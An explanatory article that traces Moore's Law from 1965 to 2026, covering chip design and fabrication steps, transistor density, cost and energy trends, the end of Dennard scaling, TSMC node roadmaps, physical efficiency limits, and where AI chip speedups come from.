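# AI hardware progress, Moore's Law and AI-assisted chip design

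## Moore's Law and the steps in making a chip

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wires between them. Gordon Moore, a chemist who later co-founded Intel, originated the observation, and people now use the term for almost any steady improvement in computing hardware.

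That improvement matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because companies train and run large AI models on AI chips, processors that they build or buy mainly for this work. Examples include Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Chip companies have also begun to use AI to design new chips, so AI might speed up progress in the hardware it runs on. Judging that possibility requires knowing what Moore's Law measures and how an idea for a chip becomes a working product.

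### What Moore claimed in 1965 and 1975

Moore's original argument, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), was about the cost of each component on a chip, such as a transistor or a resistor. Adding components makes each one cheaper at first, because they share one piece of silicon and one package. Past a certain number, the cost per component rises, because a more complex circuit has more places for a defect and the share of working chips (the yield) drops. The number of components that minimizes this cost changes over time, and in 1965 it was about 50. Moore, who ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, saw that this number had roughly doubled every year. He extended the trend for another ten years and projected 65,000 components in 1975.

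Moore forecast a doubling only in the number of components per chip at the lowest cost per component. His article also mentions that smaller circuits can run faster for the same power per unit of area, but it does not forecast a doubling of speed.

Moore drew his line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* page on the article. In Scientific American's 1997 interview *Gordon E. Moore*, he said that precision had hardly mattered to his argument. He wanted to persuade readers that integrated circuits would become the cheap way to buy electronics, at a time when most integrated circuits went into missiles and other expensive machines.

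The forecast still held when Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, checked it against the products of the intervening years. He also broke the growth down by cause. Since 1959 complexity had risen about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, which together make 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly ways of squeezing unused space out of the chip. He thought that cleverness could add at most another factor of four, because the densest device of the day, a type of memory chip, already packed its working parts almost side by side. Without that contribution, he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

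The slowdown began immediately. Moore (2006) explained in *Moore's Law at 40* that he had forecast a later slowdown because he expected a series of even denser memories of the same type. These never reached the market because stray radiation from the packaging material erased their contents.

A third version, with a doubling every 18 months, comes from the Intel executive David House. Moore never formally agreed to it, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* notes, and he told Scientific American, "I never said 18 months". Some writers also confuse the dates. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), an essay on how available hardware shapes AI research, attributes the two-year figure to the original article.

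Moore's Law is an industry trend, not a physical law. Moore called it a self-fulfilling prophecy because chipmakers knew they had to keep up with it to remain competitive, and spent accordingly. For years the industry introduced a new process node about every three years. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres, though the name no longer matches the size of any feature. Moore recalled that once companies recognised the three-year pattern, they moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead of one another.

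### Five quantities under one name

Moore remarked in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* that by 1995 the term "Moore's Law" had come to refer to almost anything in the semiconductor industry that makes a straight line on a logarithmic plot. People use it for at least five different quantities, which don't necessarily grow at the same rate.

Transistor density is the number of transistors on a given area of silicon. The number of transistors per chip is density multiplied by area, so it can rise even when density doesn't. A lithography machine can expose a piece of silicon (a die) of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, but manufacturers get around this limit by joining several dies in one package. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) reports that AMD's MI455X, an AI chip due in 2026, has 320 billion transistors on 12 logic dies. The trend in transistors per chip depends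 heavily on whether such a package counts as one chip or twelve.

Speed per chip, usually measured for AI work in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), depends on the number of transistors, how fast they switch, how the designer arranges them, and how many bits the chip uses for each number (the number format). Speed per watt is that speed divided by the chip's power use. It improved almost automatically as transistors shrank, under a rule called Dennard scaling, until the rule broke down in the mid-2000s. Speed per dollar, or price-performance, is speed divided by the inflation-adjusted purchase price, so it depends on both the manufacturing cost and the seller's profit margin.

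The five have grown at different rates. Fortune (2015) reported that Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said the performance of the company's chips had risen 3,500-fold since their introduction and their energy efficiency 90,000-fold. That is about 12 doublings of performance and 16 of efficiency. In a keynote speech covered by eWeek, Moore said he expected density to double every three years, and he put the doubling time for processor speed at about 20 months.

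Some sources give such trends as annual growth and others as a doubling time. To convert, suppose a quantity grows by a fraction g each year. After T years it has multiplied by (1 + g)^T. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for T gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g),

and in the other direction g = 2^(1/T) − 1.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (Moore, 1965) | 100% | about 1,000× |
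| 1.5 years (House) | 59% | about 100× |
| 1.7 years | about 50% | about 59× |
| 2 years (Moore, 1975) | 41% | 32× |
| 2.3 years | about 35% | about 20× |

The gap between 1.7 and 2.3 years may look like a quibble, but over a decade it comes to a factor of almost three.

### From specification to tape-out

A new process node gives chip companies better transistors. Turning those transistors into a product takes a long series of engineering steps, most of them done in electronic design automation (EDA) software. Wong and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis describe the steps from the first plan to volume production.

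Architecture comes first. The architects start from a product definition, which includes targets for power, performance and area (PPA), which designers trade off against each other when they lay out the chip. The architects decide which functional blocks the chip needs, how much memory each block gets and how much data must flow between blocks. They produce a block diagram with an area budget for every block.

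Engineers use that plan to write RTL (register-transfer level) code, which describes what the chip's logic does in each clock cycle. It looks like software, but it describes circuits that all operate at once. In most modern systems-on-chip, only 20–30% of this code is custom. The rest comes from earlier products or from vendors who license ready-made blocks.

Verification checks that the RTL does what the specification requires. Engineers mostly do this by simulation. They define the legal inputs, let a tool generate millions of random combinations and compare the results with a reference model. For critical parts they also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a property holds for every possible input. About 90% of the test cases finish quickly, but the rest can take weeks of specially written tests. When the team has met its coverage goals and no serious bugs remain open, it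 freezes the RTL and passes it on.

Much of the labour in designing a chip goes into verification. Wong and colleagues put it at up to 70% of total project effort, depending on the design, and *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper about an AI agent that designs processors, cites estimates that it takes over half of total spending. Companies invest this much because mistakes are expensive. A software company can ship a patch, but a chip company that finds a logic bug in finished silicon may need new masks, the patterned plates used to print each layer of the chip. A set of masks for an advanced node costs tens of millions of dollars.

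Next, logic synthesis converts the frozen RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The software picks the gates from a library of pre-designed cells, balancing timing, area and power. The library for a node such as TSMC's N2 has tens of thousands of entries. In 1965 Moore speculated about automatic procedures that would lead from a logic diagram to a physical circuit. Technicians still cut chip layers out of plastic film by hand in the 1970s, and the first commercial synthesis tool, Synopsys's Design Compiler, was released in 1987.

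Physical design turns the netlist into a complete layout. In floorplanning, engineers fix the outline of the chip and the positions of large blocks such as memories. Placement then assigns a location to each of the millions of small cells, and routing connects them through 10 to 19 layers of metal. These steps constrain one another. A poor floorplan leads to long wires, which delay signals, and if a signal arrives late, the team may have to go back to placement or even to the RTL. One full pass through the EDA tools takes months even for a large team, according to *VeriLoC* (2025), a paper on predicting design quality from code.

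At sign-off, the team checks that the layout follows the rules of the foundry, the company that manufactures the chip. The manuals for these rules can exceed 1,000 pages. The team also confirms that the layout matches the netlist, that every signal arrives on time and that every part of the chip receives enough voltage. A layout that passes goes to the foundry as a file of geometric shapes. This handover is called the tape-out, a name that dates from the days of magnetic tape.

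### From tape-out to volume production

The foundry makes masks from the file and then processes silicon wafers in thousands of steps. Wong and colleagues give 8–12 weeks as the typical time from tape-out to first silicon, but 3–4 months for fabrication in their overview of the chain. A customer can pay for priority and save several weeks.

The first chips then go to a test bench. Engineers check power, clock and reset first, then the debugging port, and then run software that exercises each subsystem. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) describes this order for student chips. Commercial chips also go through a burn-in, typically 72–168 hours at high temperature, which exposes parts that would fail early. The tests either show that the design is ready for production or reveal faults. If the team cannot work around a fault in firmware, it has to revise the layout, get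 new masks and wait for the factory again, and the first version of a large chip rarely goes into production.

*Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites the 2024 Wilson Research Group study, in which 14% of chip projects achieved first-silicon success and 75% ran behind schedule. Respondents reported these figures themselves in a vendor-sponsored survey, so they are weak evidence about causes, but a plan that assumes a single pass through the factory is clearly optimistic.

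Once a version of the chip passes qualification, the foundry raises output. The chip company then sorts the finished chips by speed and sells those with a few defective cores as cheaper models.

Because the stages overlap, estimates for the whole process are more reliable than estimates of how long any one stage takes. According to *Design Conductor*, it is widely understood that a leading-edge design takes 18–36 months, well over $400 million and a team in the hundreds. Hooker's older estimate, for a "next generation chip" in general, was a similar 2–3 years but only $30–80 million. Cost depends heavily on the process node, which may help explain the difference. *The Growing Challenge of Semiconductor Design Leadership* (2022), from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), puts the cost of an advanced design at $29 million on the 65-nanometre node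 of 2006 and $542 million on the 5-nanometre node of 2020.

That works out at 23% a year. A possible explanation from Wong and colleagues is that chip complexity grows by roughly 50% a year and design productivity by only about 20%. If both rates hold, the effort behind each new design must grow by about 25% a year (1.5 divided by 1.2). The match may be partly luck, because the cost figures also include software and prototypes. Still, the gap between complexity and productivity shows why chip companies are so eager for better design tools.

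### Better transistors, and better use of them

Hardware can improve through better manufacturing or better design. Better manufacturing makes transistors smaller, faster or more power-efficient, with fewer defects per wafer. Better design gets more useful work out of the transistors that the factory can already make, for instance by shortening wires or by devoting more of the chip to the arithmetic that AI models need. The process design kit, the package of rules and models that a foundry gives its customers, roughly marks the boundary between the two. It describes how the transistors behave electrically but not how to make them.

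Moore's 1975 accounting came close to making this distinction. Larger chips and finer lines came from manufacturing, and they made up a little under 60% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. "Cleverness" mixed manufacturing and design, since it included new kinds of device as well as tighter circuits. The two are still hard to separate. According to Wong and colleagues, Apple, Nvidia and AMD work with TSMC on custom cell libraries that improve PPA by as much as 15% over the standard ones, and it would be hard to assign that gain wholly to either side. The balance may also be shifting toward design, which SIA (2023) argues must provide more of the performance as process innovation slows.

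AI-assisted chip design mainly affects design rather than manufacturing. *AI Reinvents Chip Design*, in Communications of the ACM, mostly describes uses in circuit layout, cell libraries and verification, although Intel also applies machine learning to manufacturing yield. So even a chip designed by an excellent AI has to use the transistors that the foundry offers, and it spends as many weeks in the factory as any other chip. The gain within design also depends on which step gets faster. Wang separates the time to produce a candidate design, the time to establish that it is acceptable and the time to commit it to silicon, and points out that speeding up the first can leave the other two as bottlenecks.

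The two questions are then how fast hardware has improved on each of the five measures, and whether the use of AI in chip design is changing that rate.

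## Transistor density, cost and energy use since 1965

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's Rubin, an AI chip announced in January 2026, has 336 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). This 146-million-fold increase over 55 years equals about 27 doublings, or one every 2.0 years, so the two-year rule held almost exactly between these two chips.

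This average doesn't show a change in where the transistors come from, so the table below separates density from die area. The figures for Nvidia's H100 come from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), CMOS being the standard technology of digital chips. The area of Rubin's two dies, around 800 square millimetres each, comes from HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). The older rows use the manufacturers' specifications.

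| Chip | Year | Transistors | Die area (mm²) | Transistors per mm² | Doubling time since the row above, transistors | Doubling time since the row above, density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 | 1971 | 2,300 | 12 | 190 | – | – |
| Intel Pentium | 1993 | 3.1 million | 294 | 10,500 | 2.1 years | 3.8 years |
| Intel Pentium 4 | 2000 | 42 million | 217 | 194,000 | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
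| Nvidia P100 | 2016 | 15.3 billion | 610 | 25 million | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 80 billion | 814 | 98 million | 2.5 years | 3.0 years |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 336 billion | about 1,600 (two dies) | 210 million | 1.9 years | 3.7 years |

Over the whole period, density doubled every 2.7 years. It accounts for 20 of the 27 doublings in transistor count, and larger pieces of silicon account for the other seven. In the last row, Rubin has about four times as many transistors as the H100, which is two doublings. About one of those comes from density, and the other comes from Nvidia putting two dies in one package. Since 2022, the transistor count has doubled every 1.9 years per package but only every 3.7 years per die.

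The record is coarse because it includes only six chips, and choosing different ones would slightly change the result for each period. The comparison from 2000 to 2016 is also between a desktop processor and a GPU, which has a different mix of circuits. Still, density growth slowed so much after 2016 that the slowdown probably doesn't depend on which chips are compared.

### Dennard scaling and why it ended

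Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also made chips faster at no cost in power. A chip uses most of its power to charge and discharge its transistors and wires, and this switching power is roughly

P = a × C × V² × f,

where C is the capacitance (how much charge the circuit holds per volt), V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency and a is the fraction of the circuit that switches in each clock cycle.

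Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974, describes how shrinking a transistor affects its power use. If engineers reduce a transistor's voltage and every dimension by 30%, the capacitance drops to 0.7 of its old value and the square of the voltage to 0.49. The smaller transistor also switches faster, so the clock can run 1.43 times as fast. Multiplying these three factors gives 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 = 0.49, so each transistor uses about half as much power. It also takes up about half as much area, so power per square millimetre stays the same. Under this rule, each generation of chips had twice as many transistors on the same area, ran about 40% faster and got no hotter.

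The scheme depends on lowering the supply voltage, but leakage stopped engineers from lowering it further. A transistor never switches off completely, and the small current it still lets through depends on its threshold voltage, the level at which it turns on. A lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold, or the transistor becomes slow. But at room temperature, even an ideal transistor leaks ten times as much current for every 60-millivolt cut in the threshold, so a 100-millivolt cut would raise leakage about 46-fold.

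According to figures collected by Ho and colleagues, leakage rose from about 0.01% of switching power at the 1-micrometre node to roughly 10% at the 100-nanometre node. The industry's roadmap of the early 2000s projected that leakage would soon dominate. That didn't happen, largely because manufacturers moved in the 2010s to FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin that gives the gate better control over the current. With older transistors that leak 10 nanoamperes each, a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors would lose 520 watts to leakage. With FinFETs, it would lose about a hundredth of a watt.

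FinFETs didn't remove the 60-millivolt limit, so the voltage has stayed at about 0.7 volts. A circuit can theoretically switch at 36 millivolts, but one analysis that Ho and colleagues cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, with 0.2 volts needed to keep leakage acceptably low and 0.3 volts to drive enough current.

If the voltage stays fixed and the clock speeds up by a factor of 1.43 as before, each transistor uses as much power as its predecessor in half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with each generation. If the clock speed also stays the same, the heat per square millimetre still rises by 43%.

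Chip designers therefore stopped raising the clock speed. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026), clock frequencies rose from a few megahertz to 3–4 gigahertz by the early 2000s and have hardly changed since. The H100 runs at 1.83 gigahertz, slower than many desktop processors of twenty years ago. The speed at which a processor works through a single sequence of instructions rose nearly 1,000-fold between the late 1980s and 2010, and Katti and colleagues call it essentially flat after that. They argue for a different type of chip, so they have a reason to say that conventional chips have reached their limits, but the flat clock speeds aren't in dispute.

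Designers instead used the extra transistors to add processor cores, which are units that can each run their own program. Processors went from one core to 16, 32 or more. Extra cores help only if software can split its work into parts that run at the same time. The matrix arithmetic in AI models is very easy to split this way, which is one reason the end of Dennard scaling hurt AI much less than it hurt ordinary software.

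Designers also began to leave parts of a chip without power at any given moment, a practice known as dark silicon. With a fixed voltage, clock speed and power budget, a chip could run only 70% of its circuits at once after one generation of shrinking, and about a quarter after four. The actual effect was milder because voltages fell a little further and buyers accepted hotter chips. Processors went from using a few watts in the 1980s to 100–200 watts, and the H100 uses up to 700. If a chip can't run all its circuits at once, it makes sense to include specialised ones that do a single job efficiently and switch off the rest of the time.

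### Energy per computation

Koomey's law, an empirical rule named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, describes how the energy efficiency of computing improves over time. By his figures, which Ho and colleagues cite, operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, or 100-fold per decade, and every 2.7 years after that, or 13-fold per decade. The slowdown came near the end of Dennard scaling, as one would expect if falling voltage had supplied much of the gain.

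Katti and colleagues give a single figure of 1.57 years for the whole record. They trace the energy used per operation from about 100 joules in the 1940s to picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in recent AI chips. A single rate for the whole period makes today's progress look faster than it is, so the two-part version better describes current progress. For GPUs doing 32-bit arithmetic, Ho and colleagues also report a doubling time of about 2.7 years over the 15 years to 2023.

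The pace has slowed partly because shrinking improves wires less than it improves transistors. A wire's capacitance per centimetre barely depends on its thickness, and Ho and colleagues found in successive industry roadmaps that it stayed at about 2 picofarads from 2007 to 2022. The total length of wire on a chip has grown to kilometres. One 16-bit operation uses about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). Sending one bit across the chip uses about 600 femtojoules, and fetching one bit from external memory uses about 5,000. By these figures, fetching a 16-bit number takes around 500 times as much energy as the calculation that uses it.

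### Smaller gains from each node

TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes the H100 and Rubin, publishes how each of its nodes compares with an earlier one. Node names count down in nanometres (N7, N5, N3, N2) and then in ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre (A16, A14), with a further letter for variants. The table combines figures from TSMC's overview of its technologies, its 2025 announcement of A14 and three press reports, which are AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips* and *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). "Mixed chip" means TSMC's standard example design, with 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analog circuits.

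| Step | Volume production of the newer node | Logic density | Mixed-chip density | Power at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N16 to N7 | 2018 | 3× | – | −55% |
| N5 to N3E | 2023 | about 1.6× | about 1.3× | −34% |
| N3E to N2 | late 2025 | up to 1.2× | 1.15× | −25% to −30% |
| N2P to A16 | 2027 (planned) | – | 1.07–1.10× | −15% to −20% |
| N2 to A14 | 2028 (planned) | 1.23× | 1.2× | −25% to −30% |
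| A14 to A13 | 2029 (planned) | 1.06× | – | – |

Logic density doubled every 1.9 years over the three years from N16 to N7, in line with Moore's Law. From N5 in 2020 to N3E in 2023, the doubling time was 4.4 years. For the five years from N3E to A14, TSMC's figures give a total increase of just under 1.5 times, which implies a doubling time of about nine years. For a mixed chip, it is closer to eleven. These figures are TSMC's own claims, often stated as "up to", so the true gains are unlikely to be larger.

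Improvements in power use have slowed less than improvements in density. Two successive power cuts of 25–30% between 2023 and 2028 would roughly double the work done per joule, a doubling time of five to six years. GPU efficiency has improved about twice as fast, so much of that gain must come from design rather than better transistors.

According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC now also plans to release a node with small gains every year for phones and other consumer devices, and one with larger gains every two years for AI chips. TSMC (2026) describes A13, one of the consumer nodes, as a direct shrink of A14 that saves 6% of the area and lets customers keep their existing designs. The AI nodes A16 and its successor A12 deliver power through the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. TSMC had listed A16 for 2026, but volume production has moved to 2027 because of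 its customers' schedules.

The density of actual products doesn't follow these node figures closely. The H100 uses a 5-nanometre-class process and Rubin a 3-nanometre one, which should make Rubin at most about 1.6 times as dense. Yet Rubin has about 2.1 times as many transistors per square millimetre. The rest could come from tighter layouts, a different mix of circuits or how Nvidia counts transistors, but the published figures aren't detailed enough to separate these. Extrapolating from chip specifications alone therefore gives a more optimistic trend than extrapolating from the foundry's nodes.

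### Memory cells that no longer shrink

Much of a modern chip consists of SRAM, a fast on-chip memory that usually uses six transistors to store each bit. SRAM cells used to shrink along with the rest of the chip, but WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that the cell in N3E, a version of TSMC's 3-nanometre node, measures 0.021 square micrometres, the same as the N5 cell. The cell in an earlier version of the 3-nanometre node was only 5% smaller than N5's.

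TSMC's next node, N2, didn't shrink the memory cell either. TSMC's *Memory* page lists the cell at 0.021 square micrometres, the same size as in 2020, five years earlier. TSMC still made the memory as a whole 1.1 times as dense by adjusting the circuit design and the process together. Intel's cells were still shrinking in 2022, but more slowly. A new Intel node had typically cut the cell to 0.5–0.6 of its previous area, while Intel 4 cut it only to 0.7–0.8.

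WikiChip Fuse estimated the size of a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. On TSMC's N16 node, the chip would measure 255 square millimetres, and SRAM would take up 18% of that area. The chip would shrink to 56 square millimetres on N5 and 44 on N3, but the SRAM would take up 12.6 square millimetres on both, so its share would rise to nearly 30% on N3.

This explains why the mixed-chip column in the table lags behind the logic column. If logic takes up half of a chip and becomes 1.6 times as dense while the rest stays the same size, the chip as a whole becomes only 1.23 times as dense. Even if the logic shrank to nothing, density could at most double. This limit first affects designers of AI chips that rely on large amounts of on-chip memory. SRAM cells may shrink again. Imec, a Belgian research institute, has presented SRAM on a hypothetical node beyond 2 nanometres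 that is about twice as dense as in 2022, but it uses a new type of transistor and wiring on both sides of the chip.

### Whether transistors still get cheaper

Moore's original claim was about cost, so the price of a transistor is arguably the fairest test of his law. A foundry charges its customers by the wafer. The manufacturing cost of a transistor is then the price of the wafer divided by the number of transistors on its working chips:

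cost per transistor = wafer price / (transistors per wafer × yield).

For decades density rose much faster than the price of a wafer, so transistors became cheaper with every node. Wafers for newer nodes cost more because they need more steps and more expensive machines, and smaller density gains now offset less of that increase. By TSMC's figures for a mixed chip, an N3E wafer can cost up to 30% more than an N5 wafer before the cost per transistor rises. The limit is 15% for N2 over N3E and 20% for A14 over N2. Lower yields, which are common when a node is new, reduce these limits.

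Outsiders can't easily tell whether actual prices stay within these margins. TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, and large customers negotiate their own terms, so estimates of the cost per transistor depend on second-hand prices. The cost also varies by type of transistor, so logic may still get cheaper on a node where memory gets more expensive. If an SRAM cell stays the same size, nearly any increase in the wafer price raises the cost per bit.

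TSMC's choices suggest that cost has become a constraint. The newest lithography machines, called High-NA, can print finer lines. Intel plans to use them from 2027 or 2028, but TSMC has no plans to use them on any node through 2029. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, told reporters that the machines were "very, very expensive" and that TSMC's engineers kept finding gains without them. Design costs are also much higher on an advanced node, and the company that designs a chip has to spread them over every chip it sells. An older node can therefore be cheaper for a product that sells in small numbers, even if the newer node has cheaper transistors.

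### Whether Moore's Law is over

Experts disagree about whether Moore's Law still holds. Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2021), in *AI Accelerator Survey and Trends*, wrote that the trends behind it had ended, along with those for power density, clock frequency, core counts and operations per joule. Katti and colleagues (2026) say that transistor counts have continued to grow exponentially, and cite a projection of a trillion transistors per processor by the first half of the 2030s.

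Most of the disagreement over whether Moore's Law has ended comes from people measuring different things. Clock speeds have stopped rising, and density in TSMC's newest nodes is growing much more slowly than doubling every two years. Energy efficiency is improving more slowly than it used to, but it still doubles every 2.7 years. The number of transistors in a package is growing as fast as ever, and the industry has concrete plans to keep it growing.

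These plans rely on joining dies. In TSMC's CoWoS packaging, several dies sit side by side on a shared base that carries the wires between them. TSMC measures package size in reticles, one reticle being the maximum area of a single die. In 2026 it was producing 5.5-reticle packages. For 2028 it plans a 14-reticle package with room for about 10 large compute dies and 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). For 2029 it plans a 40-reticle system that fills most of a wafer. Growth from 5.5 to 14 reticles in two years would double package area about every 1.5 years. Ten dies with Rubin's density would hold around 1.7 trillion transistors, well ahead of the projection that Katti and colleagues cite.

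A foundry's plan doesn't guarantee a product. In 2025, TSMC announced that a wafer-sized system would enter volume production in 2027; it now gives 2029 as the date for the 40-reticle version. Nvidia had planned a version of Rubin with four dies but cancelled it because of technical problems, according to unconfirmed reports that HWCooling mentions.

TSMC also stacks dies, and it plans to stack A14 dies by 2029 with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as in its N2 stacks. Moving data takes much more energy than calculating, so short vertical connections can save power that shrinking the transistors would not. But stacking makes cooling harder, because heat from the lower die has to escape through the upper one.

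Putting more dies in a package doesn't restore the trend Moore originally described, because the tenth die costs about as much to make and uses about as much power as the first. The buyer gets a bigger computer and saves on connections and surrounding equipment, but the transistors themselves are no cheaper. The definition of a unit is also rather flexible. Nvidia advertises a total of 220 trillion transistors for its Rubin rack, which is a system of 72 GPUs rather than a chip. Forecasts of computing per dollar or per watt depend on density, cost and energy, and progress in each has either slowed or become uncertain.

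### The physical limit on energy efficiency

Engineers' roadmaps suggest that ordinary shrinking will add little more density. The 2022 edition of the IEEE's roadmap, which Ho and colleagues use, projects that the spacing between transistor gates will fall from 48 nanometres at the 3-nanometre node to 38 nanometres by 2037. If the other dimension shrank by the same proportion, density would rise by a factor of 1.6 in 15 years. The roadmap describes what engineers expect to build, which may differ from what physics allows.

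Ho and colleagues try to estimate the latter for energy. They ask how many 4-bit operations a conventional chip could perform per joule if engineers optimised everything for efficiency. They ignore leakage, which turns out to be small in nearly all of their scenarios, and add up two costs:

energy per operation = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²).

The first term is the energy to switch transistors, where Q is the energy per switch and N is the number of switches per operation. Landauer's principle sets a minimum for Q, because erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is a few times 10⁻²¹ joules. A transistor that works reliably needs 10 to 100 times more, so Ho and colleagues use a range from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. For N, they start from a published circuit that multiplies two 4-bit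 numbers with about 300 transistors. Perhaps a tenth of these switch in each cycle, which gives a minimum of 30. Control circuits and other overheads could raise N to 3,000.

The second term is the energy needed to charge the wires. C is the capacitance per metre, L the average length of a wire, and V the voltage. Ho and colleagues assume one wire per switch, lengths between 12.5 and 190 nanometres, and a voltage between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. They also allow for a tenfold reduction in capacitance, although the industry has made none in 15 years.

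They then repeatedly draw random values from all these ranges and compute the result each time. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. To compare the two, they divide the estimate by 16, because the work of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. The limit is then about 207 times the H100's efficiency, or 7.7 doublings.

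One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining gain could plausibly be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold, or 5.4 to 10 doublings. If halving the number of bits only doubles a chip's efficiency, the right divisor is 4 rather than 16, and the central estimate rises to 9.7 doublings.

At one doubling every 2.7 years, 7.7 doublings from the H100's launch in 2022 would last until about 2043. The chips of 2026 should already have used one or two of them, leaving about six. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) expected hardware to improve by no more than about 100-fold in 15 years, with most of the gain from chip design. They meant this to be pessimistic, but it exceeds the roughly 47-fold gain that the recent trend in energy efficiency would give over the same period.

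Katti and colleagues place the limit much closer. They write that conventional chips are approaching a floor of around 100 femtojoules per operation, and they cite Ho and colleagues as one of two sources. The H100 needs about 700 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation, so a floor of 100 would leave room for fewer than three doublings of efficiency. But Ho and colleagues' own central estimate corresponds to about 3.4 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation, some 30 times lower. The figure of 100 may instead describe what engineers can reach with current methods.

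This limit applies only to chips that work roughly as today's do, losing the energy of every switch as heat. The estimate excludes optical connections, designs that compute inside the memory, and reversible circuits, which would recover some of that energy. Any of these could in principle exceed the limit, though each would require companies to substantially change how they design and build chips.

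The limit would eventually affect prices too. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years at full power. Because the electricity cost only a tenth as much as the chip, cheaper chips could still greatly lower the cost of computing. But if chips became ten times cheaper for the same speed and power use, electricity would cost as much as the hardware, and further cuts in chip prices would reduce the total cost less and less.

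## Where the performance gains of AI chips come from

Two common figures for the progress of AI chips seem to contradict each other. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by the research institute Epoch AI, covers 47 chips that researchers used for AI between 2010 and 2023 and reports that chip speed doubled every 2.3 years. That is about 35% a year, or 20-fold over a decade, slightly slower than the two-year rule. Nvidia claims that the speed of its chips rose 1,000-fold in about the same decade, which means it doubled every year. People call this Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Merritt credits the magazine IEEE Spectrum with the name in *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on Nvidia's blog.

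Both figures are right, but they measure different things. Epoch AI compared chips on the same arithmetic, 32-bit floating point (FP32). Nvidia used the fastest arithmetic available on each chip.

The 1,000-fold figure comes from *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally. His chart runs from the K20X of 2012, which performed 3.94 trillion 32-bit operations per second, to the H100, which performs 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second if it can skip half of the numbers in one of its inputs. On ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H100 performs 67 trillion operations per second, according to Nvidia's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*. That is 17 times as fast as the K20X, or a doubling every 2.4 years, which is almost exactly Epoch AI's rate. The H100 is about 30 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones, and skipping numbers doubles its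 speed again. Multiplying 17 by 30 by 2 gives about 1,000.

Dally credits smaller number formats with a 16-fold gain, more complex instructions with a 12.5-fold gain, better manufacturing with a 2.5-fold gain and skipped numbers (sparsity) with a 2-fold gain. Nvidia moved from a 28-nanometre process to a 5-nanometre one in this period, but by his count manufacturing supplied only 13% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

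### Fewer bits per number

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. FP32 uses one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the fraction, which holds the significant digits. To multiply two such numbers, a circuit adds the exponents and multiplies the fractions.

Multiplying the fractions takes up most of the circuit, because binary multiplication works like long multiplication. The circuit multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other and then adds up the results. An FP32 fraction has 24 bits, counting a leading 1 that the format doesn't store, so the circuit needs 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products. A 16-bit number (FP16) has an 11-bit fraction and needs only 121, a ratio of 4.8. In Dally's figures for actual circuits on a 45-nanometre process, the FP32 multiplier takes up 7,700 square micrometres and the FP16 multiplier 1,640, a ratio of 4.7. Using shorter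 numbers saves much less area in addition, where a 32-bit integer adder is only about four times as large as an 8-bit one.

Neural networks tolerate lower numerical precision well. Nvidia's 2012 chips used 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) because the company had designed them for graphics and scientific computing. It later added fast 16-bit arithmetic, then 8-bit, and then 4-bit (FP4) with the Blackwell generation.

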